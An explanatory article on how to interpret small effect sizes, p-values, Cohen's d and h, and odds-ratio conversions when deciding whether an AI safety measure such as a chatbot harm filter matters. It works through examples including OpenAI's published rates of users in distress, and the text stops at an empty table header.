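# Interpreting small effect sizes when deciding whether an AI safety measure matters

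## What an effect size says, and what statistical significance does not

An effect size is a number that shows how large a difference is, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure or how many fewer harmful answers a chatbot gives after its developer adds a filter. Researchers usually report it with a second number, for statistical significance, which indicates how strong the evidence is against there being no difference at all. People who work on AI safety need both numbers to judge a safety measure, which is anything they do to an AI system or its use to reduce harm, such as changing its training, adding a filter, monitoring it or warning users. Such a measure often changes the average result only slightly, and someone then has to decide whether a small gain is worth having or a small loss of safety is tolerable.

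Suppose a company tests a filter meant to soften or block its chatbot's harmful answers. It runs 20,000 conversations with the filter and 20,000 without, and a grader scores each for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The analyst reports p < 0.001 and d = 0.05 to the product manager, who must decide whether to keep the filter. It costs money to run and occasionally blocks an answer that someone needed. The manager can't decide from either number, even though the p-value looks like proof that the filter works and the effect size looks negligible.

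### The terms, worked through on the filter

In an invented example, the mean score (the sum of the scores divided by how many there are) is 20 without the filter and 19 with it. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their mean. Statisticians calculate it by squaring each score's distance from the mean, averaging the squares (dividing by one less than the number of scores) and taking the square root. If the standard deviation here is 20 points, scores vary between conversations far more than the filter changes them.

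The absolute change is the difference in the outcome's own units, here 1 point. If the outcome is a rate, such as the share of conversations that contain dangerous instructions, the absolute change is in percentage points or cases per thousand. The relative change is that difference as a percentage of the starting figure, here 1 out of 20, or 5 percent. A fall of one percentage point is a relative change of 50 percent if the rate starts at 2 percent, but 2.5 percent if it starts at 40 percent. Readers therefore need the baseline rate, which is how often the outcome occurs without the measure, to interpret a relative change.

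Cohen's d, which bears the name of the American psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $s$ is usually the pooled standard deviation, a weighted combination of the spreads of the two groups. For the filter, d is 1/20, or 0.05. Psychologists wanted such a unit, as Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues explain in *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019), because they measure the same outcome with different questionnaires and tests, each with a scale of its own. An AI grader's 0-to-100 score has the same trouble: no one knows offhand what a point is worth. (Proportions have a counterpart, Cohen's h, and the choice of standard deviation can itself move d.)

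*The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. The model normally includes a null hypothesis, which here is that the filter does nothing. So "p below 0.001" means that if the filter did nothing, fewer than one such test in a thousand would show a gap at least this wide. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Because p is calculated by assuming that the filter does nothing, it can't be the probability that the filter does nothing, a reading Wasserstein and Lazar explicitly reject.

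A 95 percent confidence interval is, loosely, the range of true effects compatible with the data. More exactly, it comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. For the filter, the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4 points, or about 0.03 to 0.07 in units of d. It is more useful to the manager than the p-value because it excludes a true reduction of three points as well as zero, whereas the p-value excludes only zero.

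### How a tiny effect becomes significant and a large one does not

For two groups of equal size $n$, the usual test statistic is approximately

$$z = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

The z statistic is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. A standard error is the typical sampling error of the estimate. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives p below 0.05. Because z is the effect size multiplied by a term that grows with the sample size, someone who sees only z or only p cannot tell whether a significant result came from a large effect or a large sample.

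| Test | Cases per group | d | z | p | 95% interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | 20,000 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| A very large test | 100,000 | 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.000008 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| A very small test | 20 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 1.0 |

The very small test produced an estimate twenty times that of the very large one, but only the large test's estimate is statistically significant. Wasserstein and Lazar state the general rule that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough, and that large effects can produce unimpressive p-values when samples are small. A sample of 100,000 is plausible for a language model because generating another test case costs so little. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating language models, gives the same warning about tiny differences,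 and its scaling experiments used datasets of up to 100,000 examples.

The opposite mistake is to take "not significant" to mean "no effect". In the bottom row, the interval runs from a slight worsening to a very large improvement, so we learn almost nothing from that test. Its power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists, is only about one in four for a true d of 0.4. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026), a paper on insignificant results in finance, points out that anyone who treats an insignificant effect as negligible is assuming that the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter, often without checking where the interval ends.

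This happened with *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much an AI judge's verdicts shift when someone rewords the prompt. An earlier version, which tested three judges from one vendor, reported no effect on factuality tasks. That conclusion did not hold with twenty-four judges, only four of which gave estimates within ±0.02, the range the benchmark treats as practically meaningless. Ten of the twenty-four had too little data to detect an effect as large as the one they showed, so a small estimate from such a test is not evidence that the effect is small.

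Small studies can also mislead when they reach significance, because their significant results tend to exaggerate small effects. Altoè and colleagues give the example of a comparison with 33 people per group and a true d of 0.2. Only estimates beyond 0.49 reach significance, so every significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true effect, and the average exaggeration is about threefold. A manager who runs small tests and trusts only the significant results will therefore be relying on inflated estimates.

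The manager wants practical significance, a difference large enough to change what should be done. *Effect sizes*, an online chapter in a teaching text on trial design, compares two imaginary treatments. One would raise the financial wellbeing of every Australian by $2 (p = 0.04), and the other would raise it by $1,000 (p = 0.06). Only the first is statistically significant. On the usual normal approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 cents to $4 for the first treatment, and from a loss of about $40 to a gain of about $2,040 for the second. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that a p-value so near 0.05 is by itself only weak evidence, so the first treatment may do nothing, and even a gain at the top of its interval isn't worth much. It would be odd to drop the second because its p-value is 0.06 when another trial could settle the matter.

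### What a small d looks like

If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, d determines how much the two distributions overlap. The shared area is $2\Phi(-d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The chance that a random case from the better group scores better than a random case from the other is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, which is 50 percent when d is zero.

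| d | Overlap of the two curves | Chance that the better group's case wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% |

Some texts give 85 percent overlap at d = 0.2 because they divide the shared area by the whole area covered by either curve. Harmfulness scores rarely follow a bell curve, so these figures are only approximate for the filter. When a filtered conversation is compared with an unfiltered one, the filtered one is less harmful about 51 times in 100, so a reviewer could read transcripts all week without noticing a difference.

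People who use d professionally often misjudge the size of the effect it represents. In *Psychology Faculty Overestimate the Magnitude of Cohen's d Effect Sizes*, Schuetze and Yan (2023) asked 261 psychology faculty to estimate the overlap of two distributions from a given d, or to estimate d from a picture of the overlap. The faculty overestimated effect sizes by half a standard deviation, which is ten times the filter's effect, so it is better to compute the overlap than to rely on intuition.

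An effect can matter even when the two groups overlap heavily. Overlap describes how two single cases compare, but a company uses a filter on many cases. The online chapter *Benchmarks* gives the example of daily aspirin, which may cut one person's absolute risk of a heart attack by a fraction of a percent, a correlation of around 0.03, yet could prevent thousands of heart attacks if millions of people took it. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.03 corresponds to a d of about 0.06, almost exactly the filter's effect size.

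### Where 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 come from

Cohen labelled a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large in his handbook on statistical power, usually cited in its 1988 edition. His examples, repeated by Altoè and colleagues, were differences in girls' heights. The difference is small between ages 15 and 16, medium between 14 and 18 (large enough, he wrote, to be "visible to the naked eye"), and large between 13 and 18. By this convention, the filter's 0.05 is below the threshold for "small".

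Cohen meant the labels for researchers who had nothing better to go on, and he wrote that the terms are relative to each other, to the area of behavioural science, and to the particular content and method of a study. His larger purpose was to get psychologists to consider the size of effects at all. *Things I Have Learned (So Far)* (1990) lists among his lessons the importance of determining how big effects are, rather than how statistically significant they are. Unfortunately, people have since used the labels as a substitute for considering size.

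Other fields have other yardsticks. *Benchmarks* lists a survey of social psychology in which the corresponding values are 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65. It also reports a finding by Hill, Bloom, Black and Lipsey that American schoolchildren's reading improves by a d of 0.97 between first and second grade but by only 0.06 between eleventh and twelfth. A programme that adds 0.1 therefore gives the younger children about five weeks of ordinary progress and the older ones more than a year and a half. Field-specific yardsticks are a better guide than Cohen's to what size of effect to expect. But they only compare an effect with other effects, so they don't show whether a field's small effects are worth the effort of producing them.

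Neither set of labels could settle the manager's question, because d is calculated from only two means and a standard deviation. It leaves out cost, the number of people who will use the chatbot, and the severity of the harm, so a d of 0.05 on a politeness score gets the same label as a d of 0.05 on a score for encouraging self-harm. *Benchmarks* cites Glass, McGaw and Smith, who argued in 1981 that an effect of 2.0 might be poor and one of 0.1 good, depending on the benefits and what they cost.

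Some AI papers still treat Cohen's labels as judgments of practical significance. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) describes d as useful for interpreting the practical significance of a difference, then gives Cohen's three values as the guide to interpretation. Papers also apply the cutoffs inconsistently. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) calls everything below 0.2 small, whereas Cohen put "small" at 0.2 itself.

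*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) is a more consequential case. It tested a safety layer intended to make chatbots respond properly when a user may be at risk. With no earlier data on how often such systems escalate correctly, the study used h = 0.20, the "small" value for proportions, to calculate that it needed at least 197 risk-containing conversations per model for 80 percent power. That is a reasonable way to plan a sample, and close to what Cohen intended. But the study also calls this value the "minimum clinically meaningful effect", which the convention can't justify. When about half of the responses are already right, an h of 0.20 is a gain of ten percentage points. If five more people in every hundred got a proper response to a crisis, the gain would fall below that minimum, but I doubt many clinicians would call it meaningless.

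### What the manager needs to know

Wasserstein and Lazar write that business and policy decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) recommends reporting the absolute effect first, in natural units, then the relative effect, the confidence interval, the conditions under which the result holds, and finally the test result. Following this order, the analyst would have written, "The filter lowers mean harmfulness from 20 points to 19, or by 5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4 points), on a sample of ordinary conversations, p below 0.001."

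That is much better, but the manager still needs to know how much harm the filter prevents, which a grader's scale doesn't measure directly. Somebody has to find out what difference a one-point drop makes in conversations that would otherwise have ended badly, and how many such conversations the company can expect in a year.

Krishnamachari remarks that a method that improves its main metric by 3 percent but multiplies its overhead tenfold is not clearly better. A filter's overhead includes its computing bill and the useful answers it blocks, and blocking some of those answers may do harm. After estimating this overhead, the manager can work out the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would change the decision. The manager should do this before seeing the data.

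The interval partly determines how sure the manager can be. If the filter would still be worth using with an effect of 0.6 points, sampling error is no reason to hesitate. The interval does not account for errors from a grader that scores tone instead of danger, or from test conversations that look nothing like real ones, and a larger sample would not fix either problem.

Two filters can have nearly the same d even if their benefits are spread very differently across conversations. An average drop of one point could mean that every conversation became one point less harmful, which hardly anyone would pay for. It could also mean that one conversation in fifty dropped by 50 points while the rest stayed the same.

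## Expressing the effect in units that fit the outcome

The analyst got the filter's d of 0.05 by dividing the one-point fall by the standard deviation of single conversations. They could have used other standard deviations, and each would have given a different d.

### The denominator of d

The company could average ten conversations for each user before comparing. It could run the same prompts with and without the filter and measure how much the change varies across prompts. Or it could split each half of the test into ten runs of 2,000 conversations and treat each run's average as one observation. The table shows d for each option, under invented but ordinary assumptions.

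| What varies in the denominator | Standard deviation, in points | d |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 20 | 0.05 |
| Users' averages (half the variance lies between users) | 14.8 | 0.07 |
| Changes on the same prompt (the two scores correlate at 0.9) | 8.9 | 0.11 |
| Averages of runs of 2,000 unrelated conversations | 0.45 | 2.2 |

A d of 2.2 is nearly three times what Cohen called large, yet the filter has not changed. Averages vary less than the cases that go into them. If a run contains $m$ independent cases, and runs differ only in which cases they happen to contain, then

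$$d_{\text{runs}} \approx \sqrt{m}\; d_{\text{cases}}$$

Anyone can therefore raise d by putting more conversations into each run.

Run averages are still useful for avoiding what Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication, which means counting observations that depend on each other as if they were independent. A million data packets from one simulated network run are one experimental unit observed a million times, and a confidence interval that treats them as a million units will be far too narrow. An analyst can avoid this by summarising each run as one number and calculating the interval across runs. But d computed from the same run averages measures how repeatable the difference is, which is easy to mistake for its size.

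Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, which tested a safety measure for robots. The measure is a layer of software that checks a robot's planned actions against a policy, then monitors the robot as it works and intervenes when it detects a violation. They ran 200 simulated trials from each of five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random draws) and reported values of d from 16.0 to 43.3. The layer detected 61.3 percent of violations during execution, while methods that check only beforehand detected none. The standard deviations across seeds were 2.0 points for the layer and zero for the other methods, which pool to about 1.4 points. The d of 43.3 is so large because it is the 61.3-point difference divided by that small pooled figure.

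Another method, which builds safety checks into each of the robot's skills, detected 35.1 percent of violations. Qin and colleagues describe the resulting d of 16.4 as zero overlap between the score distributions. That is true of the averages for each seed, but results from single trials overlap heavily, because the new layer misses 38.7 percent of violations and the older method catches 35.1 percent. Cohen's h, which compares the two rates directly and ignores seeds, is about medium at 0.53. The layer may well be worth having, but a d of 16.4 doesn't help us decide that.

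It can be hard to tell which denominator a paper used. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five language models to sort 200 news articles by topic, with up to eight solved examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went from an F1 score of 0.525 with no examples to 0.866 with two. F1 is a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every article is in the right category. They reported a d of 10.98, but caution against treating it as a precise quantity. They attribute its size to near-zero variance in the condition without examples, where the model failed in a consistent way.

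Their formula uses the spread between articles, though, and that spread is near its maximum when a model is right about half the time. They also report d = 1.70 for Gemini Flash Lite, with a p-value of 0.23. With 200 articles per condition, a d of 1.70 would give a z of about 17 and a p-value of effectively zero. Dividing Gemini's gain by the sampling error implied by the paper's confidence intervals gives about 1.8, so the published d probably has sampling error in its denominator, which makes it similar to a z statistic.

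Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own paper, *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*. They simulated an AI tutor with 10,000 artificial learners. The tutor's grader wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct answers from learners who write non-standard English, so the tutor gives those learners material that is too easy for them. Retesting them periodically raised their final ability from 0.884 to 0.972 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first version of the paper reported d = 42.98 for retesting. The revised version explains that this figure came from dividing by the spread of averages over about 2,000 learners, which is around 0.003, so any difference of practical size would have given a d in the tens. Dividing by the spread between individual learners instead gives d = 0.83. The square-root formula predicts roughly this gap, since √2,000 times 0.83 is about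 37.

Kamalov and colleagues now use their 50 replications for the confidence interval and the individual learners for d, and they label each. The filter's analyst should do the same. The standard deviation across single conversations suits a comparison of the filter's effect with the ordinary variation between conversations, while the standard deviation across users' averages is better if the concern is what each person experiences over time. A test made up entirely of attempts to extract dangerous instructions will have a different spread from ordinary traffic, so even a d calculated per conversation doesn't carry over from one to the other.

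### Yes-or-no outcomes

Most safety tests record something simpler than a score: the chatbot either gave dangerous instructions or it didn't. The standard deviation of such an outcome follows from its rate $p$, as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is 0.5 when the rate is 50 percent and about 0.1 when the rate is 1 percent. Cohen's h allows for this by transforming each proportion before subtracting:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

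The transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent so that the sampling error of a transformed proportion is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the rate. The earlier formula for z then works with h in place of d, and two differences with the same h are equally easy to detect with the same sample size. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, use h to measure how much typos and rewordings change a model's accuracy. They calculate that h is more than twice as large for a fall from 100 to 80 percent as for a fall from 80 to 60 percent. Accuracy would have to fall from 80 to about 36 percent for the change to be as easy to detect as the fall from 100 to 80 percent.

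Suppose a safety measure cuts harmful answers from 1 percent of conversations to 0.5 percent. The table compares this with two changes that start from 50 percent.

| | 1% to 0.5% | 50% to 25% | 50% to 49.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.5 points | 25 points | 0.5 points |
| Relative change | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| h | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| d from the raw standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
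| d from the log odds | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

To estimate how many harmful answers the measure prevents, the manager needs the absolute change, which is five fewer per thousand conversations. The relative change is the share of existing harm that the measure removes. That share is one half whether the rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent or from 50 percent to 25 percent, but the second cut prevents fifty times as many harmful answers.

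h and the raw d are both tiny for the first halving because 990 of every 1,000 conversations were harmless anyway and the measure changes the outcome of only five. Anyone who picked a conversation at random from each version would almost always find two harmless ones. h is useful for planning a test. At the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, it takes about 4,500 conversations per group to detect the halving from 1 percent, and fewer than 60 to detect the halving from 50 percent. A company that can generate test conversations cheaply has little reason to care about that difference once the test is over.

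For rare harms, h also has a ceiling. A measure that cuts the rate of harmful answers from 1 percent to zero has an h of 0.20, which is Cohen's threshold for a "small" effect. When the baseline is below about 1 percent, even a perfect measure cannot reach that threshold. Near a rate of one half, a change of ten percentage points is enough to reach it. Ackerman and colleagues consider it an advantage of h that it comes with such thresholds, which developers can use to decide whether a model is robust. Their models' original accuracies ranged from 13 to 97 percent, and in that range a large effect is at least possible. If developers applied the same thresholds to a model that gives dangerous answers one time in a thousand, they would dismiss every measure.

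Their better argument for h is that relative change depends on the direction of the comparison and is sometimes undefined. A rise from 10 to 80 percent is an increase of 700 percent, but the reverse is a fall of 87.5 percent, whereas h is 1.57 in both directions. An average of many relative changes will therefore lean towards the increases. Relative change is undefined when the starting rate is zero, which can easily happen in a safety test if the old version of a chatbot gave no harmful answers in the sample and the new version gave three.

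### Converting log odds to d

The odds of an event are $p/(1-p)$, so a rate of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. In the example the odds of a harmful answer without the measure are 2.01 times the odds with it. To turn this odds ratio (OR) into a d, researchers take its natural logarithm and rescale it:

$$d = \ln(\text{OR}) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}$$

The formula is based on a model in which each conversation has a hidden tendency towards harm, and the chatbot gives a harmful answer whenever that tendency passes some cutoff. The safety measure lowers all the tendencies by the same amount. If they follow a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails, the shift needed to turn one rate into the other is exactly the log odds ratio. The standard deviation of that distribution is $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, so dividing by it expresses the shift in standard deviations. The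 result here, 0.38, is much larger than 0.06 because it measures how far the whole hidden curve moves, while the test shows only the part beyond the cutoff.

Nobody observes the tendency, so the answer depends on the distribution one assumes for it. *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism*, a protocol for a systematic review, uses a different conversion, by Cox and Snell, which assumes normal distributions with equal variances and sets the log odds ratio equal to 1.65 times d. Under that conversion, a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent has a d of 0.42. But if the tendency really is normally distributed, a shift of only 0.25 standard deviations is enough to reduce the share beyond the cutoff from 1 to 0.5 percent. The factor of 1.65 is a good approximation for middling rates (it gives the correct 0.67 for a fall from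 50 to 25 percent) but a poor one for very low rates, which are typical of the most serious harms.

The same halving of harmful answers can thus appear as an effect size of 0.06, 0.25, 0.38 or 0.42. A developer who wants to clear the "small" threshold can report any of the last three without making an arithmetical error, and a critic who wants the measure to fall short can quote h, which is 0.06.

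The conversion makes sense in meta-analysis, where researchers combine studies that measured related outcomes in different ways. *Factors associated with youth gang membership in low‐ and middle‐income countries* calls it imperfect but preferable to a separate meta-analysis for each kind of measure. *Traumatic Events, Social Adversity and Discrimination as Risk Factors for Psychosis* converts odds ratios to d, pools them, and converts the result back to an odds ratio because readers find that easier to interpret. A company with one test and one outcome doesn't need the conversion because it has no results to pool.

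A report should be wary of odds ratios because they can exaggerate the change in a common outcome. When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates. If the rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, for example, the odds ratio is 2.01 and the ratio of the rates is 2. But a fall from 50 to 25 percent halves the rate and divides the odds by three.

If 10 of 1,000 conversations are harmful without the measure and none of 1,000 are harmful with it, the odds ratio is infinite. *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, a review that covers rare events such as permanent exclusion, adds 0.5 to every cell of the two-by-two table in such cases. Doing that here gives a d of 1.68, while adding 0.1 gives 2.55, so the size of the effect depends heavily on a constant the analyst picked. Cohen's h needs no added constant and stays at 0.20. *Cohen's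 h for detection of disease association with rare genetic variants* reports that, in simulated and public genetic data, h was less biased than the odds ratio and substantially more powerful at detecting associations with rare variants. That is a reason to prefer h for detecting whether a rare outcome has changed, but not for judging whether the change is large enough to justify the measure.

### Severity scales and judge scores

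Many evaluations grade harm in steps, for example 0 for none, 1 for mild, 2 for serious and 3 for dangerous. Taking an average of such grades assumes that each step up adds the same amount of harm, and the ranking of two versions can depend on that assumption. Here are invented results for 1,000 answers from each of two versions of a chatbot:

| | None (0) | Mild (1) | Serious (2) | Dangerous (3) | Mean |
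|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 890 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.13 |
| New version | 940 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0.10 |

The new version lowers the mean by almost a quarter (d = 0.07 in its favour) but doubles the number of dangerous answers. It gives 60 fewer mild answers and 10 more dangerous ones, so it is better only if one dangerous answer does less harm than six mild ones. The scale counts one dangerous answer as equal to three mild ones, and anyone who accepts the mean also accepts that weighting, though few people would agree to it if asked directly.

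Krishnamachari recommends Cliff's delta for outcomes that have an order but no fixed spacing. It is the probability that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. Because it uses only the order of the grades, it doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal. It still favours the new version here, by 0.05, because it counts the difference between a dangerous answer and a mild one the same as the difference between a mild answer and a harmless one. It therefore can't settle a question about severity. To address severity, the developer can either report the count at every level or choose the level that matters before testing and treat the outcome as yes or no. If the chosen level is dangerous answers, the rate went from 1 percent to 2 percent.

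A fall from 90 to 80 in an AI judge's score needn't remove as much harm as a fall from 20 to 10, even though scores from 0 to 100 and probabilities look more exact. Small shifts may also have no consequence. Kamalov and colleagues had three small open models judge 40 correct answers to science questions, each written once in Standard English and once with the features of second-language writing, and told the models to ignore the language. Phi-4-mini gave the second-language version a lower probability of being correct for 98 percent of the answers, but the average difference was 0.001 and no verdict changed. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average difference was 0.055, and two of the 40 verdicts changed from right to wrong. A shift in a judge's score matters if it moves cases across a threshold that triggers an action, such as a refusal or a referral to a human, so the report should give the number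 of cases that crossed.

An inconsistent judge also makes d smaller, because noise in its grading increases the standard deviation in the denominator. If half the variance in the filter's scores is noise from the judge, a perfectly consistent judge would have given a d of 0.07 instead of 0.05. The company could raise d towards 0.07 by averaging several gradings of each conversation, without changing the filter.

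### An order for reporting

Suppose the test of the measure that halves harmful answers used 20,000 unrelated conversations in each group. The analyst could then report it to the manager as follows:

1. Counts and baseline rate: 200 harmful answers in 20,000 conversations without the measure (1 percent), and 100 in 20,000 with it.
2. Absolute change: a fall of 0.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.67 points.
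3. Relative change: a fall of 50 percent, with an interval from 36 to 61 percent.
4. A standardized measure, if anyone needs one for planning or pooling: h = 0.06. For the filter's harmfulness score it would be d = 0.05, with the pooled standard deviation of single conversations as the denominator.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the counts should come before the absolute effect, which is first in Krishnamachari's order. Readers can calculate everything else from the counts, and percentages alone don't show how few cases there may be. Qwen2.5-7B wrongly rejected 0 of 40 correct answers in Standard English and 2 of 40 (5 percent) in second-language English. That difference is an h of 0.45, close to Cohen's "medium", but the p-value is 0.5.

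## Converting a small average shift into harms at scale

The measure that halves harmful answers prevented 100 of them in 20,000 test conversations. To estimate what it would prevent in use, the analyst can multiply four numbers:

$$\text{harms averted} = N \times p \times r \times s$$

Here $N$ is the number of uses in some period, $p$ is the baseline rate of failures, $r$ is the relative reduction and $s$ is the share of failures that cause harm. Suppose the chatbot has 10 million conversations a year. Without the measure, 1 percent of them, or 100,000, would contain a harmful answer, and the measure prevents half of those. If one harmful answer in a thousand leads to an injury, the measure prevents 50 injuries a year, although its h is only 0.06.

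The company can read $N$ from its logs and estimate $p$ and $r$ in tests, as long as the test conversations resemble real ones. It can't estimate $s$ from a test in which a grader scores the answers, because nobody acts on them. It could also easily overstate $s$ by counting everyone who comes to harm after a bad answer, because some of them would have come to harm after a good one. If 3 in 1,000 people come to harm after a bad answer, and 2 in 1,000 would have after a good answer in the same situation, $s$ is 1 in 1,000.

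The same calculation applies to a small loss of safety. If a new version raises the rate of harmful answers from 1 to 1.05 percent, h is 0.005, and the company should expect 5,000 more harmful answers and five more injuries a year. But a large $N$ doesn't by itself favour a filter, because it also multiplies the useful answers the filter blocks.

### OpenAI's figures for users in distress

OpenAI has published some of these factors for ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI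 expands dots agents* (2026) gave "more than 1.2 billion" in December.

Multiplying the rates by 1.2 billion users gives 840,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) did the second calculation with 900 million users and got 1.35 million. The user count can change quickly. In *OpenAI*, an interview with the company's consumer product lead, Kantrowitz reports a rise from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. If the number of users grows by a fifth, the failure rate has to fall by a sixth to keep the number of failures constant.

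Both totals are rough, partly because the conditions are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the users who express suicidal intent and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If the true share were 0.05 percent, the detector would flag 0.145 percent of users, almost exactly OpenAI's figure, and about two-thirds of them would be false alarms. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates. The true number could also be higher, since a detector misses people who hide their intent.

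Some users show signs of both conditions, so adding the two totals would count them twice. Multiplying a weekly total by 52 (which gives 94 million for suicidal planning or intent) doesn't give the number of people per year, because the same person may appear in many weeks. The rates are more than a year older than the latest user count, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. They also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because people who already feel that way may turn to it for help.

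To calculate how many harms a safety measure averts among people at risk, we need to know how often ChatGPT answers them badly and how much the measure reduces that rate. OpenAI announced the estimates along with an update to GPT-5, its default model at the time, and measured the reduction in three ways. The table shows the decline in answers that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines or that clinicians judged undesirable.

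| | Real traffic | Automated test on hard cases | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% (from 73% of answers to 8%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated test compared it with an earlier GPT-5, so the columns shouldn't match exactly. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Real traffic is the best source for $r$ here because $N$ counts real users. Later tests show larger reductions, but they used simulated conversations. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays OpenAI's report that newer models followed its policies in about 99 percent of responses in long simulated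 conversations about self-harm, up from 86 percent for an earlier model.

The announcement does not give $p$, the share of at-risk conversations in real traffic that went wrong before the update. The 23 percent from the automated test is not an estimate of $p$, because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad answers. It therefore does not show that 414,000 people a week were getting a bad answer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

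We don't know $p$ or $s$, so the next table uses invented values for them. We also assume that each of the 1.8 million people has one such conversation a week and that the update prevents 65 percent of bad answers.

| Share of answers that were bad | Harms averted a year if 1 bad answer in 100,000 causes harm | If 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 610 |
| 10% | 61 | 6,100 |

The highest result is a thousand times the lowest, and nothing OpenAI has published rules out either. Replacing 65 percent with the clinicians' 52 percent would lower every entry by only a fifth. OpenAI could therefore learn more by having clinicians read a random sample of real at-risk conversations, which would narrow the range of plausible values for $p$, than by running the benchmark again.

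News reports can't supply $s$ either. Digital Trends cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting after long ChatGPT conversations, and cautions that these associations do not establish cause. Journalists hear of only some cases and don't know how many bad answers led to no harm.

### What a shifted average does to the tail

Sometimes nobody has counted the failures, and the analyst has only an average severity score and a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, it is possible to work out how many cases lie beyond a harmful level. Suppose harm occurs when a conversation's severity is more than $t$ standard deviations above the original mean. A measure that lowers every conversation by $d$ standard deviations reduces the harmful share from $\Phi(-t)$ to $\Phi(-t-d)$. For d = 0.1:

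| Harm begins | Harmful cases per million, before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 500,000 | 460,000 | 8% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 22,750 | 17,860 | 21% |
| 3 standard deviations above | 1,350 | 968 | 28% |
| 4 standard deviations above | 32 | 21 | 35% |

An effect of d = 0.1 is half of what Cohen called small, but a measure that shifts a normal distribution down by that much prevents 28 percent of the cases beyond three standard deviations. The reduction is this large because a bell curve falls by a larger proportion with each step away from the mean. Moving it left by $d$ multiplies its height at a point $x$ by $e^{-xd-d^2/2}$, which lowers the curve by 26 percent at three standard deviations and by more further out. However, the number of cases prevented falls as the threshold for harm rises, from about 4,900 per million at two standard deviations to 11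 per million at four.

For the filter in the first section, which has a d of 0.05, the same calculation gives a 15 percent reduction in conversations that score above 80, which is three standard deviations above the mean of 20. But those scores can't follow a bell curve, because the scale starts at zero and a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20 would put about 16 percent of conversations below zero.

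The shape of the tail makes a large difference. The next table again uses d = 0.1 and compares the bell curve with two alternatives. One is a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with exponential tails that shrink by the same proportion with every step outwards. The other is a power law in which the share of cases beyond a point falls with the cube of its distance from the mean, so extreme cases are much more common.

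| Harm begins | Bell curve | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
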